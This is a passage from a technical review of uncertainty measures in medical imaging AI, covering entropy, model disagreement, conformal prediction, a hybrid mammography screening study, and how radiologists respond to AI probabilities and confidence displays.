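The simplest measure of uncertainty is entropy, which needs only the model's probability of disease, *p*:

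H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy is 0 bits when the model gives a probability of 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.30, the two terms are 0.52 and 0.36, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. At *p* = 0.02, they are 0.11 and 0.03, so it is 0.14 bits.

Suppose dense tissue hides most of a tumour and the network does not respond to the visible part. The rest of the mammogram resembles thousands of healthy ones, so the network gives it a cancer probability of 0.02 and an entropy of 0.14 bits, as it would for a healthy woman. The uncertainty comes from the same processing that missed the tumour, so entropy can expose a miss only if the lesion raised the probability, but not enough to trigger a mark.

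Entropy is also mismatched to screening decisions, because it peaks at a 50% chance of cancer and radiologists recall women at much lower probabilities. At the invented 5% recall threshold used earlier, where decisions are closest, entropy is only 0.29 bits. For a woman with a 40% chance of cancer, recall is an easy decision, but entropy is 0.97 bits. The mismatch matters less for a network whose raw outputs are not calibrated, since an output of 50% may correspond to a much lower real risk.

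Entropy still picks out errors better than chance. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarised an experiment in which a network withheld its answer on the 30% of predictions with the highest entropy. Among the remaining 70%, the balanced error (the average of the error rates on diseased and healthy cases) was 25–36% lower than when the network answered every case. If balanced error behaved like an ordinary error rate, about half of all the errors (45–53%) would still be among the answers the network gave.

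Results of this kind also look better the more answers a model withholds. *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* points out that a measure that counts only the cases the model answers can make withholding every answer seem best. The withheld cases go to a doctor, who also makes errors, so the fair measure is the combined accuracy of the model and the doctor.

### Disagreement between models and unfamiliar images

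Another approach is to train several networks on the same task, each from a different random start, and see whether they agree. A cheaper version, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts of it switched off. Disagreement is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the separate entropies. Three invented pairs of networks show what it adds:

| Probabilities from two networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
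|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

In the top row, the networks all rate the image as ambiguous, while in the middle row their results conflict. The bottom row shows either a healthy scan or a cancer that both networks missed.

Disagreement between networks exposes a miss only if at least one of them responds to the lesion. Networks often share weaknesses, even when their designs are very different. In *CONRep*, Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2026) tested a model that generates text and a model that matches images with phrases on ten kinds of chest X-ray finding. The two models' AUCs across the findings had a correlation of 0.94, so findings that were hard for one were nearly always hard for the other. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher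 and Brinker (2025) cite studies in which these more elaborate methods did not consistently beat the plain confidence of a single network.

Ghesu and colleagues designed a network whose output includes a measure of uncertainty. The network produces one amount of evidence for disease, *e*⁺, and another against it, *e*⁻, and the uncertainty is 2 / (*e*⁺ + *e*⁻ + 2), which equals 1 when there is no evidence either way. A missed nodule can still get a low uncertainty, because a network trained on many healthy scans learns to treat a normal appearance as evidence against disease. If it misses a nodule and produces 38 units of evidence against disease and none for it, the uncertainty is 2/40, or 0.05. The measure did track errors overall. Rejecting the most uncertain chest X-rays, fewer than 25% of the total, raised the AUC by 8%, to 0.91, but this doesn't show how many of the remaining misses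 had low uncertainty.

Software can also check whether a scan resembles the training scans, usually by measuring how far the model's internal representation of the scan lies from those of the training scans. This should catch an unusual scanner, a badly positioned patient or an implant that the training set lacked. It is poorly suited to a small cancer in an otherwise typical mammogram, because nearly everything in the image resembles the training scans.

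### Guarantees that leave out the people with cancer

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model and needs a calibration set of cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, give the standard recipe. For a guarantee of 90%:

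1. For each calibration case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high result means a bad prediction.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest. With *n* cases, take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff *q*.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose own result (1 minus its probability) is no higher than *q*.

In a yes/no task, the system treats a set containing only "cancer" or only "healthy" as a confident answer, and a set containing both or neither as uncertain.

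The guarantee covers all cases together, and in screening nearly all cases are healthy. Suppose that four of 1,000 calibration mammograms show cancer and that the result at position 901 is 0.05. The system will then include "healthy" whenever the probability of cancer is at most 5%, and "cancer" only when it is at least 95%. If the model gives a tumour a 2% probability of cancer, the set contains only "healthy", which is a confident miss. All four cancers could be missed this way without breaking the guarantee, because it allows about 100 errors in 1,000 cases.

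Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. The sets met the overall guarantee, but they contained the right answer more often than guaranteed for harmless moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. They also show that in a yes/no task, a system could meet a 90% guarantee even if every confident answer were wrong. It would answer "both" for 90% of patients and give a single wrong answer for the other 10%.

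The fix is to compute a separate cutoff for each class. With 100 calibration cancers, the cutoff for "cancer" is the result at position 91. If that is 0.97, the system includes "cancer" whenever its probability is at least 3%. A tumour at 4% now gets both answers, so the system marks it as uncertain. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark of 15 datasets, separate cutoffs raised coverage of the rarer class by 61.7 percentage points on average. The datasets were tables of numbers rather than images, and most came from outside medicine. The problem is also milder in some imaging tasks. In *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024), even the worst method covered about 93% of scans with pathology, against a target of 95%.

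A guarantee for each class limits confident misses, but a 90% guarantee is too loose because it allows up to 10% of cancers to receive the set "healthy". A program that flags 90% of cancers misses the other 10%, so all of its misses could be confident. Ensuring a warning on at least half of them would require a 95% guarantee, and raising the guarantee marks more healthy women as uncertain.

Calibration also requires many cancer cases, which accumulate slowly in ordinary screening, and a hospital may need to collect a new set when conditions change. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the overall guarantee failed on images from new clinics and held again after they recalibrated on 1,000 of those images. It also failed when the mix of diseases changed. Using a separate cutoff for each class solves the problem of a changing disease mix, because each cutoff depends only on cases in its own class,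 but it does not protect against a new scanner.

### How often screening programs miss cancers confidently

Large screening datasets show how many cancers get a very low AI score. The cancers that radiologists found without AI are the most relevant, because automation bias could lead radiologists to miss them. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, only 1.8% of the cancers found at screening in Norway were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports 2.7% for a similar split of 30,724 Norwegian examinations done with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography.

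These figures are encouraging for premise 1. If a display labelled the lowest-scoring 70% as certain and the rest as uncertain or suspicious, about 98% of the cancers that radiologists find unaided would not be labelled certain. At the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 that double reading found in MASAI, the 1.8% that were labelled certain would amount to about one woman in 11,000. But the display would also withhold that label from 30% of women, nearly all of them healthy, and it would use only the ordinary score, not a measure of uncertainty.

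Some of the remaining confident misses are not subtle. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* tested an older version of such a program on 9,581 Swedish examinations. According to the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, the program gave seven of the 68 cancers a score of 5 or less out of 10. All seven were invasive, and six appeared as spiculated masses in women with dense breasts. Spiculated masses have lines radiating from the centre and are a classic sign of cancer. A radiologist working alone could well recognise one, so false reassurance would do the most damage in these cases.

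Interval cancers again scored much lower than cancers found at screening. The top-scoring tenth of the million Norwegian examinations contained only 38% of the interval cancers, compared with 93% of the cancers found at screening. Many interval cancers could not have been caught by any reader, though. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had scores between 1 and 7. On 12 of those 19, they saw nothing suspicious even in hindsight. A warning on those 12 scans would have satisfied premise 1 but failed premise 4.

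### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands carried out the most direct test of uncertainty in screening. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes their dataset of 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. They used half of the data to set thresholds and the other half to test them.

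*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compared eight measures of uncertainty for a program that found suspicious regions, estimated the probability of cancer in each, and combined the results into a score for the whole examination. Some measures used Monte Carlo dropout and others used only the program's probabilities, and each covered either the most suspicious region or all of them. The best measure was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. When this entropy was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination in the usual way.

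| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| AUC of the AI | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Who decides on recall | AI alone | Two radiologists |

The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.6, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for ordinary double reading. It missed one cancer that screening had found, where the AI's decision not to recall the patient was classed as certain. The patient was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, visible as calcifications. The AI gave the examination a score of 30 out of 100 and an entropy of 0.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 13% for the region, so "certain" meant only that the entropy was below the chosen threshold. One radiologist had also passed the examination as normal, while the other had rated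 it suspicious enough for a biopsy. Two other cancers scored 40 and 44, too low for the AI to recall, but were sent to radiologists because their entropies were 0.86 and 0.98.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's misses fell in the certain group. The certain group had about 3.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the uncertain group about 5.3, for a total of 9.1 (the group figures are rounded). When the researchers set the AI to match the specificity of double reading, its sensitivity was 61.6%, according to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025), so it missed about 3.5 cancers per 1,000. Its sensitivity in the certain group was 85.4%, so it missed about 0.5 per 1,000 there, or roughly one in six of all its misses. The uncertain group contained the other 84%, compared with the 62% that a random selection of the same size would have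 contained.

The hybrid system lost only one cancer that the radiologists had found, so most of the confident misses were presumably interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed too. Premise 1 therefore held well in this experiment for cancers that radiologists catch on their own, but only because the system treated six in ten examinations as uncertain. If a display put warnings on that many mammograms, readers would have little reason to single out any one of them.

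Another limitation was that the measure covered only the step that classified regions, not the earlier step that detected them. If that earlier step missed a tumour, the program would compute its uncertainty from some other part of the breast. The researchers accepted this because the region detector was highly sensitive.

Entropy may explain less of the reduction in radiologists' workload than the results suggest. A system that ignored uncertainty and used only the score to clear women had to send 91.1% of examinations to radiologists to perform as well as the hybrid system. But it left every recall to radiologists, whereas the AI alone made 19% of the recalls in the hybrid system. Because entropy is calculated from the probability, a limit on entropy amounts to two cutoffs on the probability, one low and one high. Much of the reduction may come from letting the AI clear women below the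 low cutoff and recall those above the high one.

This study was retrospective, and its design routes cases without showing radiologists any AI output. Their verdicts came from ordinary screening between 2003 and 2018, so the AI could not have biased them, and the experiment cannot test premises 2 to 4. Premise 4 is in some doubt because a warning tends to send readers back to the scans that they find hardest themselves. Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Ghesu and colleagues similarly found that their measure tracked readers' errors on chest X-rays.

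### General-purpose models and drafted reports

General-purpose AI models can output confidence ratings in words or numbers. RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether those ratings match the models' accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer earned points in line with the stated confidence, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

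The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but it did not score highest, so diagnosing well and abstaining when appropriate are partly separate skills. Several models would have scored much higher by answering less often. Models with downloadable weights and models built for medicine did especially badly, attempting almost every case and often giving wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

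In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of RadLE as a set of complex cases of the kind that radiologists routinely struggle with. It therefore tests whether a model can name a disease more than whether it can detect a small lesion on a scan that looks normal. The overconfidence is still a reason to doubt premise 1 for the models that draft reports.

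Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) introduced ConRad, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to rate its confidence in its own drafts out of 10. Before training, 43% of statements rated 6 or higher were factually correct, compared with 45% of those rated 10. After training, the figures were 47% and 64%. However, the trained model rated 4,634 statements 6 or higher and gave only 53 of them a 10.

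Elyassirad and colleagues applied conformal prediction to drafted reports instead. It worked for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). With a 95% guarantee, the AUC was 0.93 on the 66% of X-rays where the model was certain and 0.67 on the rest. For fractures, the model was certain about only 7% of X-rays, and its AUC on those was not clearly better than on the rest (0.76 against 0.67). The model detected 79% of effusions but only 33% of fractures, so the uncertainty signal was weakest for a finding that the model usually missed. The researchers also set one cutoff per finding for healthy and diseased patients together, so the guarantee does not apply to patients with fractures as a separate group.

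They also rated whole reports by how well the text matched the image. Reports that the system labelled certain had an average similarity of 0.738 to the radiologist's text, barely above the 0.722 for uncertain ones. The lowest category was clearly lower, at 0.654.

Missed findings are harder to flag in drafted text, because a confidence rating has to attach to a sentence. If the draft does not mention the lung nodule, there may be no sentence about nodules to rate. A system could instead rate a fixed list of findings, including those it considers absent, as Elyassirad and colleagues did with ten findings. Like the mammography programs, it could then flag the nodule only if the nodule had raised the model's probability at least a little.

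## What radiologists do when they see the model's uncertainty

When a program misses a cancer but shows high uncertainty for that scan, the display prevents a missed finding only if the radiologist understands it, searches harder because of it and finds the cancer. There is less evidence about these steps than about the software. Most experiments have measured trust, confidence or overall accuracy, and few have counted the findings that readers missed.

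### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on how radiologists respond to an AI's probabilities, a simple kind of uncertainty display. The 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They used a slider to give the probability of each finding and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

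The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray. In the main version of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions. In another version, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. Everyone first studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and learned that the program had performed about as well as experts.

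Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%, so "accuracy" means agreement with this panel. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (white patches in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. These results do not separate missed findings from false alarms.

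By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, the AI was more accurate than only 43%. Seeing the AI's output shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities were off by 22.6 percentage points on average, and seeing the AI's output increased this error by 0.3 points, well within the range of chance. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%.

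Although the AI had no average effect on radiologists' accuracy, they became more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%. They became less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range, where an uncertainty display would show a warning. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists also reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it. The panel judged the findings present in only about 15% of assessments, so much of the extra error was probably false alarms.

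The average benefit at low AI probabilities may also hide harm to some patients. On these X-rays, the radiologists lowered their own probabilities on average, which was right for most patients because most did not have the finding. A few did have it, and the AI had confidently missed it. The radiologists presumably lowered their probabilities for these patients too, which would have been wrong, but the average cannot show this.

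### How far radiologists move towards the AI

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log posterior odds = *b* × (AI evidence) + *d* × (own log-odds)

The radiologist's own log-odds are the logarithm of the odds they would give without the AI. The AI evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the AI's output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1. Automation bias corresponds to *b* > *d*, and automation neglect to *b* < *d*.

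The researchers estimated the weights from 11,420 assessments in which the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI. They found *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, a clear sign of automation neglect.

Take the earlier example of a reader who is 80% sure that a mass is cancer and then sees that the program has not flagged it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The weights come from chest X-rays, so applying them to a mammogram is only an illustration. Without logarithms, the formula raises the odds and the ratio to the power of their weights and multiplies the results:

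1. The reader's own odds of 4 to 1, raised to the power of 0.88, become 3.39.
2. The AI's ratio of 0.1, raised to the power of 0.26, becomes 0.55.
3. Multiplying them gives odds of 1.86 to 1, or a probability of 65%.

The ideal reader ends at 29%. A radiologist with the estimated weights is therefore much less likely than the ideal reader to dismiss a cancer the AI missed, but also less likely to dismiss a harmless finding the AI correctly cleared.

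Part of this apparent neglect comes from how radiologists state probabilities. Someone who says "95%" about findings that turn out to be present 80% of the time will seem stubborn, because the formula uses the 95% without correcting it. When the researchers first converted the radiologists' stated probabilities into observed frequencies, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own opinion, though both were still well below 1. With these weights, a reader whose 80% was correctly calibrated would end at about 38%, close to the ideal.

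This suggests that the radiologists' main problem was overconfidence in themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from an online experiment in which people checked facts with AI help. The participants gave the AI too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. An uncertainty display would not correct that error, since it describes only the AI's reliability.

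The AI's effect also varied widely among radiologists, and about 48% of those in the chest X-ray experiment became more accurate with it. Later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit, but radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

### Counting the same shadow twice

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, an error separate from how much they trusted it. Both look at the same X-ray, so a hazy patch that worries the radiologist will often raise the AI's probability too. Of three fitted versions of the formula, the one that ignored this overlap matched the radiologists' answers much better than the two that allowed for it.

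In a hypothetical example, 15% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same patch. If the AI has detected nothing else, the probability should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who ignores the overlap treats the AI's 30% as new evidence of disease because it is twice the usual rate. In odds, the AI's estimate is 0.43 to 1, compared with 0.18 to 1 for the average patient, a ratio of 2.4. Giving this evidence full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 51%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own assessment, the estimate rises to about 37%.

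This could explain why middling AI probabilities did harm. A radiologist who knows that most patients are healthy can reasonably take 30% as a reason for suspicion, even though a designer might think of it as expressing doubt. But if the AI usually gives such a prominent patch 60%, then 30% should make the radiologist less suspicious, and a radiologist who ignores the overlap will become more suspicious instead.

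Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how a reader who ignored overlap would respond to the AI's output, then checked how accurate the real radiologists had been. A negative number in the last column means they were more accurate with the AI.

| Expected response of a reader who ignores overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
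| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes nearly cancel out (+0.2 points), which is consistent with the lack of an average benefit. The researchers also proved that if readers give their own opinion full weight, giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm. Such readers move in the right direction and never too far, so whenever the AI changes their decision, they switch to the one an ideal reader would make.

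### Withholding the output when the AI is unsure

If radiologists do worse when they see uncertain outputs, the software could hide those outputs. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the AI's output. Their method uses the AI's probability to pick the option with the lowest cost, including the cost of errors and about $10 for the radiologist's time.

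Few cases went to radiologists working with the AI. When the AI was confident, it did better alone than radiologists who had seen its output. When it was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without its output. Reading also took about 4% longer with the AI. For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If the cost were very high, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists were ideal readers, they would see the AI's output in every case they read.

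The Dutch hybrid system that RSNA described followed the same principle, sending uncertain mammograms to radiologists who saw no AI output. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts about chest X-ray software for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. One participant recommended that the software either suppress ambiguous outputs or clearly flag them as uncertain.

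However, withholding uncertain outputs may be a poor way to prevent missed findings. These outputs made radiologists more suspicious, so hiding them could reduce detection as well as false alarms. The calculation weighted errors using the radiologists' own recommendations, and the median radiologist treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm. A screening programme with the 5% recall threshold used earlier would treat a missed cancer as 19 times as bad, which could reverse the conclusion that withholding helps.

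Hiding uncertain outputs in a hospital could also mislead radiologists, because an empty screen could mean either that the AI found nothing or that it was unsure. In the experiment, radiologists could infer nothing about a case from a missing AI output. If radiologists in a hospital take "unsure" for "found nothing", withholding the output gives them the same false reassurance as an AI miss. The software would need to indicate that it had withheld its output, but that notice is itself an uncertainty display, and radiologists may respond to it differently from those in the experiment.

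The online fact-checking experiment supports the opposite policy for uncertain cases. The best approach was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to show people its full output when it was not, although almost all the benefit came from automating the confident cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the method behind this result relies on an assumption that usually fails when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. A radiologist and an AI look at the same image, so the chest X-ray results are probably the better guide for radiology.

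Uncertainty may not be the best criterion for deciding when to withhold a model's output. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes software that estimates how much an output would reduce a person's expected errors, and shows it only if the reduction is large enough. On benchmark data, this beat both showing everything and showing nothing. In user studies, people also made better decisions this way than when they chose when to see the output, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

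### Confidence scores alongside a prediction

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of showing radiologists how certain a program is. Four radiologists judged whether 200 breast masses were benign or malignant. Biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant. They first judged each mass without help, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the program's answer with its certainty as a percentage. They could change their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.8% on average, and sensitivity from 75.5% to 79.3%.

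Each radiologist changed about 21 answers. Judging by the published percentages, about seven of these changes correctly replaced "benign" with "malignant", and about three wrongly replaced "malignant" with "benign". The assistance therefore prevented more missed cancers than it caused.

The certainty percentage never appeared without the prediction, so it may have contributed nothing to the improvement. All four radiologists said the percentage affected their trust in the program, and they reported changing their minds when it reached 70–80% and the heatmap looked plausible. The percentage was the probability of the predicted class, not a separate measure of uncertainty. The experiment could not test whether showing uncertainty makes readers search harder, because the researchers cropped each image around the mass.

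In *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format* (2025), five radiologists and three trainees assessed chest X-rays for COVID-19 with no AI, a one-word summary, a graph of probabilities, a heatmap, or a heatmap and graph together. The AI changed about 1% of decisions about whether the disease was present for the better and fewer than 1% for the worse. Most decisions were correct without it, so there was little room for any format to help. With the more complex displays, reading tended to take longer, and readers looked back and forth more often between the X-ray and the AI output. Some of the extra time may have gone to studying the display, so longer reading is weak evidence of a more thorough search.

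Radiologists also made few changes in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, an experiment on lung nodules in CT scans. After seeing the AI's results, they changed which nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, and added nodules in 23 of those. The type of AI output made no significant difference. Their confidence about which nodules were present changed much more often, in 82 assessments, and rose in 75 of them.

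Radiologists may misunderstand a confidence score. The radiologists Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed wanted to see confidence levels and to know how the software calculated them. One AI expert warned that a high score does not guarantee that the heatmap points to the right place. A radiologist who overlooks this could dismiss a correct finding because the highlighted area looks normal.

### Misses despite a low-confidence warning

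The most revealing evidence on missed disease comes from pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope or on a screen. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to classify 115 throat biopsies, with and without AI, as normal tissue, one of two grades of precancerous change, or invasive cancer. The screen showed the AI's answer, a confidence percentage and a "high" or "low" label. The percentage reflected the gap in probability between the AI's top two answers.

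The pathologists missed cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancer slides when they used the AI. Their sensitivity without it was 82.7%, which works out to about 54 misses in 312 readings. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of the 35 missed readings. Those 19 readings involved only six slides, and the screen showed low confidence for all six.

The model therefore flagged its answer as uncertain in all of these joint misses, as an uncertainty display requires, but the warnings did not prevent them. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had recognised the cancer without the AI. The less experienced pathologists in particular accepted the AI's answer despite the warning. In the other 14, the pathologist had also missed the cancer when reading alone, so even a warning that prompted a careful second look might not have helped. Damaged tissue or awkward cuts made some of the slides hard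 for anyone to interpret.

Even with the uncertainty display, pathologists sometimes relied too little on the AI as well as too much. In 12 readings, the AI had correctly identified cancer with high confidence, but the pathologist called it a precancerous change.

The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without the confidence scores, so the scores may have prevented other misses. The researchers suggest making low confidence easier to notice, for instance with a pop-up alert. An alert might work for a handful of slides, but probably not if it appeared on most scans.

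Two other experiments suggest that confidence scores have limited influence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses, though some of those classifications had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged the experts to agree. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the AI appeared confident and 7.69 when it appeared uncertain. If clinicians stay almost as confident when the AI is uncertain, they have little reason to look again.

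AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that high model confidence was associated with correct decisions when readers used language models, but that could simply be because confident models are more often right.

### Trials that vary only the display

A fair test would randomly assign some readers to see the AI's answer with its uncertainty and others to see the same answer without it. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes such a trial with 30 pharmacists. Each completed 200 mock checks of filled prescriptions, half of them with AI help. The AI gave 15 pharmacists only its answer and showed the other 15 its confidence as well. Its advice was wrong 21% of the time.

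According to a summary in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a display of the AI's confidence protected pharmacists against wrong advice to approve an incorrectly filled prescription and sped up their decisions. Without the display, bad advice reduced their accuracy. This result is encouraging for radiology because approving the wrong medicine because the AI has approved it is much like passing a cancer that the AI has not flagged.

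But pharmacists checking a prescription know what they are looking for, while radiologists must search a large image for something that may not be there. The pharmacists also received wrong advice in about one check in five, often enough to learn that the warnings mattered. AI misses are far rarer in screening, so most warnings would appear on healthy scans.

Another experiment, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, found that pharmacists who saw a plot of the AI's uncertainty trusted the AI more by the end than those who did not. Greater trust is useful only in cases where the AI is right, and a trust rating does not show whether the increase was limited to those cases.

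No radiology trial appears to have randomised an uncertainty display and counted missed findings. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies in all of medicine that tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, clinicians did better overall with the display but worse when the AI was highly certain, which suggests that the display may do harm when the AI misses a finding with high certainty. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain.

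### Too little weight on average, too much on some cases

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the Taib experiment, however, when the AI failed to flag cancers that readers had found on their own, the readers missed nearly half of them. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every finding the AI covered, even when it was low. In the Taib experiment, the program showed no score for regions it did not outline. A radiologist who sees "8%" knows that some risk remains, but has to guess how much when no score is shown. Radiologists may trust an unmarked region more than they would if they saw its score, although neither experiment compared the two formats.

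The tasks also differed. Agarwal's radiologists answered a question about each listed finding, so the AI could not stop them from considering it, but a radiologist searching a mammogram may never notice the cancer. The updating formula does not cover this kind of error because it assumes that the AI output doesn't change the radiologist's own evidence. If the output makes a radiologist search less, that evidence gets weaker. In the fact-checking experiment, people did reduce their effort when the AI was confident.

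Even readers who give the AI too little weight can make omission errors. The median radiologist in Agarwal's study treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which means recommending follow-up once the probability exceeds about one in three. If the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, an ideal reader would drop any finding that they had put below 83% before seeing the output. A reader with the estimated weights would drop only those below about 47%, but these still include findings between 33% and 47% that they would have followed up alone. When the AI is wrong, some of those are missed disease. An experiment that concentrates on AI misses, as Taib's did, will find many such errors, but most of them won't be visible in an average over all cases.

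This problem is worse for subtle disease, because the AI and the radiologist tend to miss the same cases. A missing AI mark is then weaker evidence than usual that disease is absent. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will give the missing mark too much weight in these cases, even if they give the AI too little weight in most others.

Reliance can also grow as radiologists get used to a program. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists again differed widely, with some rejecting half of the positive results and others accepting nearly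 all of them.

When the AI found no embolism, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. Most of those patients presumably had no clot, so high agreement alone is not evidence of automation bias. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no embolism in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, and some clots may have dissolved with treatment. Clots that both the radiologist and the AI missed also count as agreement, so the agreement rate cannot be used to work out how many there were.

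## Boxes, heatmaps and written explanations

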